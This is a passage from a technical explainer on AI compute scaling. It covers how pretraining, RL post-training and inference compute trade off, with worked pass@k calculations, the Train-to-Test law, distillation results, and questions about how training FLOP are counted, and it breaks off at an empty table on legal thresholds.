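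Pretraining loss was also a better predictor after RL than before it. The fitted curve explains 70% of the variation in scores before RL and 98% of the variation in R. R is an extrapolation for the smaller models, since 10^20 FLOP is at the top of the range tested, but the fit is nearly as good at 10^18 FLOP.

Because loss differs from compute, Shen and colleagues also tested predictions based only on model size and number of pretraining tokens. They left out one run at a time, fitted the formula to the other 35, and predicted the missing run's scores. The typical error was 1.9 points, or 1.0 when they supplied the measured loss. When they left out every 680-million-parameter run and predicted those scores from the smaller models, the error rose to 4.8 points.

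The formula accurately predicted how high a run's scores would be, but it was much worse at predicting how an individual run would progress. For more than half the runs, a flat line at the run's own average score would have fitted better than the predicted curve, partly because many of the curves hardly rose.

### More pretraining text makes RL gains steeper

Ten times as many pretraining tokens raised the slope B by 1.6 to 1.9 points, depending on which model size Shen and colleagues left out of the fit, while ten times as many parameters raised it by only 0.4 to 1.4 points. A model that gained 5 points from each tenfold increase in RL compute would therefore gain nearly 7 if it had seen ten times as many games in pretraining.

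Better-pretrained models may have steeper slopes because their ceilings are higher, not because they learn more from each answer. Raising an S-curve's ceiling makes it steeper in the middle even if nothing else about it changes. Shen and colleagues could estimate ceilings only for the 20-million-parameter model, where they ranged from 12% to 47% and rose as pretraining loss fell. On the easiest puzzles, the strongest models instead had shallow slopes because they had little left to gain.

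### How to divide a fixed budget

When total compute is fixed, more pretraining leaves less for RL, so Shen and colleagues looked for the split that gave the highest score at each total. With the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Some of that increase comes from holding the model size fixed, since a very small model soon stops benefiting from more games. When they also used their formula to choose the model size, the best share rose less, from about 20% when the 50-million-parameter model was best to about 28% when the 680-million-parameter model was. The exact share matters little, because scores barely change near the optimum.

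These figures are for a single attempt at each puzzle. When a puzzle counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, RL added little to the larger models' scores and sometimes lowered them, and extra pretraining was often the better use of compute.

Shen and colleagues repeated the test in mathematics with 14 versions of a language model of about 1 billion parameters, each pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. They gave every version the same fine-tuning and RL. Again, lower loss went with higher scores after RL, and the slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the token count. Because the experiment used only one model size, it can't separate the effect of more text from the effect of more compute.

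### EvoLM and the limits of general pretraining

Results are less encouraging when the pretraining text isn't closely related to the test. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 language models, mainly with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and varied each training stage in turn. They pretrained the models on general educational web pages, mid-trained them on mathematics, then used fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on two mathematics tests for five models, all with the same 50 billion tokens of mid-training. The compute estimates exclude mid-training.

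| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 4.8 × 10^20 | 12.1% | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 9.6 × 10^20 | 12.8% | 17.5% |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 1.9 × 10^21 | 14.1% | 20.1% |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 1.9 × 10^21 | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 3.8 × 10^21 | 22.0% | 27.8% |

Quadrupling the smaller model's pretraining compute added 2 points after RL, while doubling the larger model's compute added 12. Of the two models with equal compute, the smaller scored more than 4 points higher. Each row reports only one model, so chance may account for some of these differences, but pretraining compute alone predicts these scores poorly.

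Qi and colleagues found that returns to general pretraining became small at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, both before and after RL. Beyond that point, some scores on tests outside mathematics fell. The chess models kept improving at more than 250 tokens per parameter. Shen and colleagues suggest that the two results are compatible, because if the score after RL depends on pretraining loss, it will level off when the loss does. The results probably also differ because every chess game is relevant to solving chess puzzles, while most web pages teach a model little about mathematics.

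Mid-training had a much bigger effect. A 1-billion-parameter model that went straight from 160 billion tokens of web pages to fine-tuning scored 6% on a school arithmetic test. Adding mid-training on 42 billion tokens of mathematics and 8 billion tokens of the original web text took 31% more compute and raised the score to 21%. Reinforcement learning also improved results more after longer mid-training, and sometimes made them worse when there was no mid-training.

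Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reached a similar conclusion by applying RL to partly pretrained versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised its score on school arithmetic from about 2% to about 18%, though some runs at this stage did not improve. RL helped less on harder competition problems. Making the model four times as large raised its scores on these problems but did not increase the gain from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text, which increased the pretraining data by 20%, made the gain much larger. By the usual rule, the larger model used more than three times as much pretraining compute as the model trained on the extra text.

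### Whether RL adds ability or sharpens it

Pretraining may still matter partly because RL only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. If so, pretraining sets an upper limit on what RL can achieve.

The best-known evidence for this view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared open base models with versions trained by RL. Each model had up to hundreds of attempts per problem, or more than a thousand in some tests. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then went ahead. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version with 128 attempts each. In another experiment, RL raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26% to 43%, but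 the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and in five of the six clear cases they found at least one fully correct chain of thought. They also found, on only two problems, that a base model assigned high probability to its RL version's answers. Qi and colleagues saw the same trade-off in EvoLM, where the share of problems solved within 16 attempts fell after four passes through the RL data even as correct answers became more common.

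Whether RL adds ability depends on how often a model must solve a problem before we say it can. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. If RL raises its success rate to 50%, a test that allows 1,024 attempts shows only a modest gain. Most users would find that the model now often solves a problem it used to fail. Even with a thousand answers to choose from, they usually couldn't have identified the correct one.

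### What the chess puzzles add

In chess, researchers can track how RL changes a model by calculating the probability it gives to every legal move. Shen and colleagues did this for a 50-million-parameter model before and during RL, and sorted the changes in probability by puzzle difficulty.

On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually already among the model's top three, and RL made it more likely, as Yue and colleagues' account predicts. On hard puzzles, RL more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave a wrong move about 95% probability and the right one almost none. After RL, the right move ranked first, but another wrong move still had substantial probability.

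Both sides of the dispute can therefore be describing the same training run. On problems the model can already solve easily, RL mostly concentrates probability on answers it already gives. On harder problems, RL makes some nearly absent answers more likely and others much less likely, so the total number of problems solved in many attempts may not change.

However, a move can count as "nearly absent" and still have a 4% probability. Such a move would almost certainly turn up within 128 attempts, so finding it doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues. The case for new ability is stronger when a solution needs several unlikely moves in a row. If a puzzle takes three moves with a 4% chance each, the full solution appears about once in 16,000 attempts. RL that makes each move likely would then produce a solution the earlier model would hardly ever have found.

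### When RL goes beyond the base model

Several controlled experiments support this explanation. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on artificial arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 steps. RL never increased the share of those problems that the model could solve within 128 attempts. It raised that share on longer problems by as much as 42 percentage points when it used problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the model could sometimes solve. RL also extended the skill to problems set in a different context when 1% of the pretraining data came from that context, but not when 0.1% or less did.

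*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how sharp the threshold can be. Qu trained three small language models on two operations on strings of digits, but not on combining them. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any combined test problem in 64 attempts. After RL, two still scored zero and the third reached 48%. In its training logs, the third model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before RL, so RL had some correct solutions to reward.

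Developers can create those first successes in other ways. Qu used 100 to 300 worked examples of combined problems. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that mixing in easier problems let a model learn problems it had never solved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used guidance from a teacher model on problems at the edge of the base model's ability, and raised scores at both 1 and 256 attempts. Some of that gain presumably came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers beat its base at every number of attempts.

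Studies disagree about whether fine-tuning causes the narrowing. Bansal and colleagues conclude that it does, because RL applied directly to a base model raised scores for both 1 and 32 attempts, and the score for 32 fell only when fine-tuning came first. But in mathematics, Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models and still found the narrowing. The number of attempts may account for the difference, since their base models often needed more than 32 to match the RL-trained models. Another difference is that Bansal and colleagues' base model had been trained on only 50 billion tokens, so it had far more left to learn.

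### From small models to frontier systems

The largest chess pretraining run used about a fifty-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. Prediction errors in the chess study more than doubled when Shen and colleagues extrapolated to a model 3.4 times larger than any in the fit, so the fitted numbers can't be applied to leading models. For instance, the best RL share of 20 to 28% isn't evidence that DeepSeek should have spent more on RL for R1. Shen and colleagues present their results as a description of how the stages interact, not as forecasts for language models.

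Chess also leaves out much of what makes language models hard to predict. The puzzles have one correct answer that software can verify, and solving them takes no knowledge of the world. Every model in the study had the same kind of pretraining text and the same RL recipe, whereas leading developers differ in both. The study's best predictor was loss, but companies rarely publish loss figures, and figures from different companies are comparable only if they come from the same test text. An outsider therefore can't use loss to compare, say, a Claude model with a GPT model.

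Evidence from more realistic tasks is limited. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared two versions of a coding model on SWE-bench Verified, one with an extra 100 billion tokens of mid-training. That version scored 2 points higher before RL and 2.6 points higher after 20 updates, but the experiment was a single run and too short for RL to raise either model's score.

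## Formulas that predict accuracy from training and inference compute together

A formula that takes both pretraining and inference compute as inputs would show how much of one can replace the other. Researchers looked for such trade-offs before reasoning models existed, first in board games.

### Early exchange rates

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 small neural networks to play Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, and a bigger tree takes more inference compute. On a 9-by-9 board, a network with ten times the training compute needed about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a more flexible curve to one of these networks and accurately extrapolated how its strength grew with more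 search.

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much inference compute could replace training compute for several other techniques. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* summarises their estimate as one to two orders of magnitude of inference compute for about one of training compute, and finds a similar rate among released models. The rate depends on how easily answers can be checked. In the table that Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces, six orders of magnitude more inference compute, spent on repeated attempts, could replace up to three of training compute when checking was easy. When checking was hard, repeated attempts could replace only one order of magnitude of training compute, using about 1.5 of inference compute. The table has no figure for chain of thought, because models at the time either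 used it or didn't.

Epoch AI used these rates to work out how a developer should divide its compute. If β tenfold steps of training replace α of inference, the cheapest way to reach a given performance spends this share of the total on training:

training share = α ÷ (α + β)

Jones's rate gives training 54% of total compute, and the range from Villalobos and Atkinson gives it 50 to 67%. The rest goes to all the inference the model does over its lifetime, not to a single answer. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* adds that the trade-off works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

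The month before OpenAI announced o1, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared the benefits of training and inference compute for language models in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They gave a version of Google's PaLM 2 extra inference compute on MATH problems and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. The smaller model either revised its answers or searched among partial solutions, using a second model to score each step.

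To keep total compute equal, the smaller model gets whatever the larger one would have cost in additional pretraining and inference. If the larger model has M times the parameters and the same training text, the usual counting rules give

inference multiplier = M + 3 × (M − 1) ÷ R

where R is the number of tokens generated over the model's lifetime divided by the number of pretraining tokens. The 3 comes from dividing the 6 in the training rule by the 2 in the inference rule. For M = 14, the three loads that Snell and colleagues tested allow very different amounts of inference:

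| Lifetime inference load (R) | Inference multiplier for the smaller model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 260 |
| 0.79 | about 63 |
| 22 | about 16 |

With a fixed compute budget, a heavily used model has much less inference compute available for each question. On easy and medium questions, or at low loads, extra inference usually beat the larger model. On the hardest questions extra inference barely helped, and more pretraining worked better. The amount of inference compute needed to match a given amount of pretraining therefore varies even within one benchmark.

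*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported a more extreme case, in which a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a well-chosen search method beat Llama 3.1-405B on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. In such pairings, the smaller models used 100 to 1,000 times less total compute. Both this study and Snell and colleagues' favour the smaller model because the larger one had no search of its own. Snell and colleagues also did not count the compute used to judge each question's difficulty, which took 2,048 answers per question.

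### Pass@k and the trouble with averages

Repeated attempts are the easiest form of inference to put into a formula. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score on a benchmark is the average of this quantity over all the problems. It is tempting to put the model's average success rate into the formula instead, but the result is too high. Take two problems that the model solves 90% and 10% of the time. The average is 50%, which suggests a pass@4 of 1 − 0.5^4, or 94%. The correct calculation treats each problem separately:

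- First problem: 1 − 0.1^4 = 99.99%
- Second problem: 1 − 0.9^4 = 34.39%
- Average: 67%

Extra attempts can barely raise the success rate on the first problem, and the model still fails the second most of the time after four attempts. Any spread in difficulty has this effect, so two models with the same single-attempt score can gain very different amounts from repeated sampling.

In practice nobody knows p exactly. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard estimate of pass@k, which takes a sample of more than k answers and calculates the share of all possible groups of k that contain at least one right answer. If 2 of 10 answers are right, 70 of the 210 possible groups of four contain no right answer, so the estimated pass@4 is 67%.

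The spread of difficulty also determines the shape of the curve. The chance of failing a single problem falls exponentially with k, but improvement on a whole benchmark often follows a slower power law because the problems still unsolved are the hardest ones. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Item Response Scaling Laws* that this power law appears only when single-attempt success rates have a particular distribution, with many very hard problems. A curve fitted on one benchmark may therefore have the wrong shape for another.

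Their own method gives each question a difficulty z and each model an ability θ, as in the statistics of school exams:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d(θ − z)))

Here d is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Across 6,612 checkpoints (saved versions of models), ability rose linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. Putting p into the pass@k formula would give a score that depends on both pretraining and the number of attempts. But Truong and colleagues tested the two parts separately, and their evidence on repeated attempts comes from only 12 models and 120 questions.

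### The Train-to-Test law

The most complete attempt at a joint formula is the Train-to-Test law, which Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) published in April in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. It predicts pass@k from the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the number of attempts k. The version for loss is

average of −log(pass@k) ≈ E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

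E is a floor that no amount of compute removes. The next three terms are penalties for having too few parameters, too little training text and too few attempts, and each shrinks as the corresponding quantity grows. The other letters are constants fitted to data. Without the last term, the formula is the Chinchilla law of 2022, named after a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. It implies that a given amount of training compute yields the lowest loss at about 20 training tokens per parameter. Training on more tokens than that is called overtraining.

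The second version predicts accuracy directly and deals with the problem of averages:

1. The Chinchilla law predicts the loss on the task from N and D.
2. An S-shaped curve converts the loss into μ, the average success rate for one attempt.
3. Another fitted formula converts the loss into ν, which measures how closely the individual problems cluster around that average.
4. μ and ν define a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that describes how success rates are spread between 0 and 1.
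5. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over that distribution gives pass@k.

With a = μν and b = (1 − μ)ν, the last step has an exact answer:

pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k) ÷ B(a, b)

B is the Beta function, which standard mathematical software can calculate. If μ is 50% and all problems are equally hard, pass@4 is 94%, as in the mistaken calculation above. If success rates are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1 (ν = 2), pass@4 is 80%. If ν is 0.56, which matches the spread of the two example problems, pass@4 is 66%, close to the true 67%.

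Both versions have the same two limits on compute:

6ND ≤ training budget

2Nk ≤ inference budget

The inference budget covers one token from each of the k attempts. At 140 billion FLOP, a 70-billion-parameter model gets one attempt and a 1-billion-parameter model gets 70. The smaller model can also train on 70 times as much text for the same training budget. Shrinking the model increases the parameter penalty but reduces the penalties for limited training text and few attempts, so the best model is smaller than it would be with only one attempt. Because the training and inference budgets are separate, the law helps to choose a model's size but doesn't directly give the amount of compute to move from training to inference.

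### What the small models showed

Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to 106 checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million parameters, using eight tasks simple enough for models of this size. Four were existing tests, such as predicting the last word of a passage, and four were sets of short questions they generated with larger models. Both versions of the law favoured much smaller models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

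The clearest results come from checkpoints that were all pretrained with 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP. The number of attempts below is calculated from an inference budget of 2 billion FLOP and rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Chinchilla-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37M parameters, 27 attempts) | 18.4% (901M, 1 attempt) |
| Last word of a passage | 49.9% (37M, 27 attempts) | 27.3% (455M, 2 attempts) |
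| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84M, 12 attempts) | 5.8% (901M, 1 attempt) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14% (149M, 7 attempts) | 0.07% (611M, 2 attempts) |

The overtrained models also scored higher on the other four tasks. Under the training rule, the 37-million-parameter model was trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, while the largest was trained on about 5 per parameter. Their arithmetic scores differed by a factor of three despite equal pretraining compute, so predicting such scores also requires the model's size and the number of attempts. The ARC-Easy result is much less informative because both models failed almost every question.

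To test extrapolation, the researchers fitted the law to 85 standard checkpoints and predicted the results of 21 new overtrained ones. The loss version had a relative error of 2.8% and the accuracy version 8.4%, and both predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved. After fine-tuning on three of the tasks, the best amount of overtraining was smaller but still above the Chinchilla level. For instance, after supervised fine-tuning, an overtrained model scored 66.8% on one science test and the standard one scored 57.6%.

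Developers were overtraining long before this law, mainly because small models are cheaper to run. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, about 4,500 per parameter. The law adds a second reason to overtrain, but Roberts and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 10^25 FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest training budget in their data.

The scoring is an even bigger obstacle to using the law for reasoning models. A problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct, even if a user couldn't tell which one. The study calculated pass@k from the probability that each model assigned to the correct text, without sampling any answers.

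Repeated sampling is also a poor stand-in for long reasoning. The inference budget ignores the length of an answer, so an attempt of 10,000 tokens counts the same as one of 10. The attempts are also independent, whereas a chain of thought can build on its earlier steps or correct them. The law therefore can't predict how much a model like o1 gains from thinking for longer.

### Pretraining and attempts do not simply add up

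In the loss version of the Train-to-Test law, going from one attempt to ten lowers the predicted loss by the same amount for every model. Schaeffer and colleagues found a different pattern in Pythia, a family of open models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. They fitted a separate curve for each number of attempts:

−log(pass@k) = E(k) + c(k) ÷ C^α(k)

C is pretraining compute, and all three fitted quantities depend on k. On GSM8K, pretraining made more difference when the models had more attempts. The exponent rose from about 0.12 for one attempt to about 0.38 for the largest number of attempts, so ten times the pretraining compute removed 24% of the reducible part of the loss in the first case and 58% in the second.

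Such fits also depend heavily on how developers trained the models. The floor for a single attempt was about 2, which means no amount of pretraining would raise the score above about 14%. Many later models score close to the maximum on the same test, so the floor is specific to Pythia's training recipe. Even within the Pythia family, predictions for the largest model were reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of that model's compute.

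*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation, using a simple mathematical model in which some problems are inherently less predictable than others and the failure rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. More training data makes that fall steeper, up to a limit set by the hardest problems. The model implies that compute should go to training until the curve stops getting steeper, and then to more attempts. Because the model covers training only the last layer of a network and assumes a perfect checker, this rule is a hypothesis about large language models rather than a measured result.

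The accuracy version of the Train-to-Test law can represent this kind of interaction because its spread of success rates changes with pretraining loss. It is the more realistic version, even though it did worse on the new checkpoints.

### Modelling the chain itself

A made-up example shows why a chain of thought needs a different formula. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A single pass succeeds with probability 0.8^10, or 11%, and ten independent passes give a pass@10 of 68%. If the model can instead notice a failed step and retry it once, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole chain 66% of the time. This takes about 12 steps, compared with 100 for the ten passes.

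Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, treat inference as a partly random search for a solution through a network of skills. Training determines which skills the model has. From a simplified version of this theory, they derive the chance of success and the compute required for a single chain of reasoning, a branching tree of partial solutions, majority voting and picking the best of several answers. The best method depends on the difficulty of the task and the ability of the model, as Snell and colleagues also found.

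The theory also reproduces the linear relationship between accuracy and the logarithm of inference compute, but brute-force sampling produces it too, so this is a weak test. A stronger one would be to fit the theory to several models and predict a new model's scores at a new chain length, as Roberts and colleagues did for repeated attempts. The theory's main advantage is that it can treat a longer chain and an extra attempt as different uses of the same compute.

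### Reasoning distillation against a larger model

None of these formulas settles whether a developer with a fixed budget should train a small model to reason at length or a larger one to answer briefly. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) tested this choice with distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce a stronger model's answers.

Their teacher, Qwen3-235B, answered the same prompts with thinking on and off, so the two sets of training examples differed only in whether they included reasoning. The students were five Qwen2.5 base models, each trained on one set or the other. The table lists average scores after training on 1.3 million general examples, first for the short-answer student and then for the reasoning student.

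| Parameters | Open-ended mathematics | General multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7% → 22.4% | 49.6% → 43.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1% → 43.7% | 65.2% → 65.0% |
| 3 billion | 39.9% → 55.4% | 72.0% → 75.6% |
| 7 billion | 45.0% → 66.3% | 79.1% → 84.2% |
| 14 billion | 53.6% → 74.7% | 82.3% → 90.4% |

Reasoning students nearly always do better than short-answer students of the same size, and the 3-billion-parameter reasoning student even beat the largest short-answer student at mathematics. But reasoning examples are 5 to 20 times as long, so training and running a reasoning student both take more compute. On open-ended mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter short-answer student matched the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning student, which took 1.6 times as much compute to train. On general multiple choice, the same short-answer student did about as well as the 3-billion-parameter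 reasoning student, which took five times as much.

The paper is less clear about larger models. In one passage, short-answer models do better at every size when training compute is equal, but in another, reasoning students of 7 billion parameters and above are among the most efficient for both training and inference. For mathematics, the short-answer models tested were too small to settle this. Judging by the two ratios above, a short-answer model would need roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters to match the training compute of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning student. The largest in the experiment had 14 billion, so the comparison depends on extending a fitted curve.

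The equal-compute comparison also leaves out pretraining, because Boizard and colleagues count only the compute for training on the teacher's examples. This favors the larger student, whose base model took more compute to pretrain. Leaving it out is reasonable for someone who downloads an open model. But a company that pretrains its own needs more than twice as much compute for a 7-billion-parameter base as for a 3-billion-parameter one on the same text, and counting that compute would make reasoning look better.

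The comparison of inference compute does not have this problem. On open-ended tasks, reasoning students matched or nearly matched short-answer students that used the same inference compute per answer, and at 7 billion parameters or more they could do better. On multiple choice they were mostly less efficient, because their answers were 10 to 15 times as long for a modest gain. Separate tests in law, programming and physics showed the same difference between formats, so answer format mattered more than subject. These results come from distillation into fairly small models and could differ for RL on a large one.

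A developer can combine short answers and reasoning in the training data. Students that trained on short answers first and then on reasoning for the last 25% of the examples got most of the improvement with much less training compute. When the researchers shuffled the two kinds together, with reasoning making up 25 to 50% of the examples, the students improved at mathematics and still wrote short answers. Above 50%, they wrote out long reasoning almost every time and no longer saved inference compute.

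## Proposals to count and plot all three kinds of compute

The formulas for combining training and inference compute have no separate term for post-training, although RL and distillation produced some of the largest gains described so far. One remedy is to report pretraining, post-training and inference compute separately for every benchmark result. Briski's *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, an explainer from the chip maker Nvidia, describes a separate scaling law for each.

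On a chart, each kind of compute would have its own logarithmic axis, and a colour or label would show the score. Testing one model at five token budgets would give five points along the inference axis, because the model's pretraining and post-training compute stay the same. More RL on the same base model would move a result along the post-training axis.

### Why a single total fails

It would be simpler to add everything up:

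total = pretraining + post-training + questions answered × inference per question

A developer pays for the first two terms once, but for inference on every question. The total therefore depends on how much people use the model, which has no effect on its score. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, ignoring post-training, the counting rules give these totals:

| Questions answered | 1,000 tokens per answer | 10,000 tokens per answer |
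|---|---|---|
| 200 (a small benchmark) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 billion (a busy service) | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

In the first row, ten times as much inference increases the total by four parts in a hundred million, though it could raise the score by tens of points. In the second row, the same change multiplies the total by seven.

Adding only pretraining and post-training compute makes more sense, since both are used once per model. But reasoning training probably took well under 1% of R1's training FLOP, so V3 and R1 would have almost the same total despite a 41-point gap on AIME 2024.

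Reporting the three kinds of compute separately still doesn't show what the compute was used for. Forethought points out that the version of o3 OpenAI tested on ARC-AGI had extra fine-tuning for that benchmark. A FLOP count wouldn't show this. Forethought also recommends plotting human performance and brute-force sampling on the same chart as a model's inference curve. At its high setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per task, compared with about $3 for an untrained person. If costs fall fourfold a year, closing this 1,000-fold gap would take about five years.

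### Training and inference across released models

In August 2026, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow in the technical governance programme at the research institute MIRI, plotted two of the three axes. The data combined scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a testing company, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by training compute and tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

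Models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. Scores rose with token use and then levelled off. In a similar chart of training compute against tokens, results with equal scores formed rough L-shaped curves. Near the corner of the L, a developer can trade training compute for inference compute. Along one arm, even a large increase in inference barely makes up for less training, and along the other, even a large increase in training barely makes up for less inference. To reach the same score on the long-document test, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP.

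These averages describe the best models in each group and leave out the scatter below them. They can therefore be consistent with Epoch AI's index, where nine reasoning models with similar compute differed by almost nine points. The groups with high and low token use also contain different models, so the curves don't show what any one model would gain from extra tokens.

OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models allow a closer comparison. OpenAI released them on the same day, and the larger had about nine times the training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher across the token budgets tested. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, each tenfold increase in tokens also raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more from extra tokens.

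Each of those slopes comes from only two reasoning settings, but together they suggest that larger models make better use of tokens on harder tests. If so, inference on such tests is a poor substitute for training, because the smaller model falls further behind as both use more tokens. Snell and colleagues likewise found that extra inference barely helped on the hardest questions.

### Checking the exchange rate

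Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of training compute costs about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference. That is within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated. The figure comes from the number of tokens that models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. One group needed 1.6 million tokens, and a group with ten times the training compute needed 111,300:

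log₁₀(1,600,000 ÷ 111,300) = log₁₀(14.4) ≈ 1.2

The published numbers therefore give a rate of about 1.2. A rate of 1.4 would require a 25-fold gap, or about 2.8 million tokens for the first group.

The grouping adds more uncertainty than this discrepancy does. Each training-compute group spans half an order of magnitude, so models from two groups nominally one order apart could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 orders. The same token gap would then imply a rate between 0.8 and 2.3.

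The token counts are totals for a whole benchmark run. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if each was asked once, the two groups used about 8,100 and 560 tokens per question. The second figure is lower than GPT-4o's average of 711 on competition mathematics. The chart therefore probably compares reasoning models that used less training compute with ordinary models that used more. Part of the apparent tradeoff between training and inference compute would then come from reasoning training, which the chart doesn't measure.

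Tokens are also not FLOP. By the inference rule, a token from a larger model takes more compute, so the gap in compute is smaller than the gap in tokens. How much smaller depends on what the larger model's developer did with ten times the training compute:

| Use of the extra training compute | Ratio of active parameters | Gap in inference compute | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on more text | 1 | 14.4-fold | 1.2 |
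| Equal growth in parameters and text | 3.2 | 4.5-fold | 0.7 |
| All on more parameters | 10 | 1.4-fold | 0.2 |

The middle row follows the Chinchilla pattern, but real models vary. The larger GPT-OSS model has only 1.4 times as many active parameters as the smaller one. At that ratio, the 14-fold gap in tokens would be about a tenfold gap in compute.

The difference affects how a budget is divided. In Epoch AI's formula, a rate of 1.4 puts 58% of lifetime compute into training, while the rate in the middle row puts 40% there. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that tokens are an imprecise measure of inference compute, and that the data are too sparse to show whether the exchange rate is changing.

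### What belongs in the training count

Even the training axes depend on what is included. The choice can make a large difference, as with DeepSeek's version of Llama 3.1-8B, which was trained on 800,000 examples written mostly by a DeepSeek reasoning model. The estimates below assume the same two or three passes through the examples as for R1.

| Compute included | Post-training (FLOP) | All training (FLOP) |
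|---|---|---|
| The Llama model's own training | 4 to 6 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Plus writing the examples | 7 to 9 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Plus the teacher's RL | about 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Plus the teacher's pretraining | about 10^22 | 4.5 × 10^24 |

The post-training figure can vary by a factor of about 20, and the total by nearly four. The first row gives the extra compute needed to use the examples if a developer already has them. The last row is closer to the compute needed to produce the model from scratch. But DeepSeek trained six small models on these examples, so adding all of the teacher's compute to each model's total would count it six times.

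Synthetic data, meaning text written by another model, can take more compute to generate than to train on. If the generating model has ten times as many active parameters as the model being trained, generating a token takes 20N FLOP and training on it once takes 6N, where N is the smaller model's active parameter count. Counting only training would leave out more than three-quarters of the compute.

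RL raises a similar question about answers that a developer generates and then discards. In the earlier example, where the developer discards nine-tenths of all tokens, each remaining token takes 26N of compute, so counting 8N would include less than a third of the total.

Developers discard whole models too, as DeepSeek did with R1's second-stage model. A rule that counted only the compute behind the final parameters would omit that model's RL, although R1 depended on its answers.

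There is less reason to count failed runs. Developers may learn from them, but they don't change the released model's parameters. It makes sense to leave them out when predicting a benchmark score and to include at least some of them when estimating what a new company would need to spend. Final runs were a minority of R&D compute at the three companies Epoch AI studied, so counting every experiment would more than double the total.

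### Counting rules in law and policy

Laws have to settle some of these questions because they use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The main rules and proposals differ in both their thresholds and what they count:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What counts |
|---|---|---|
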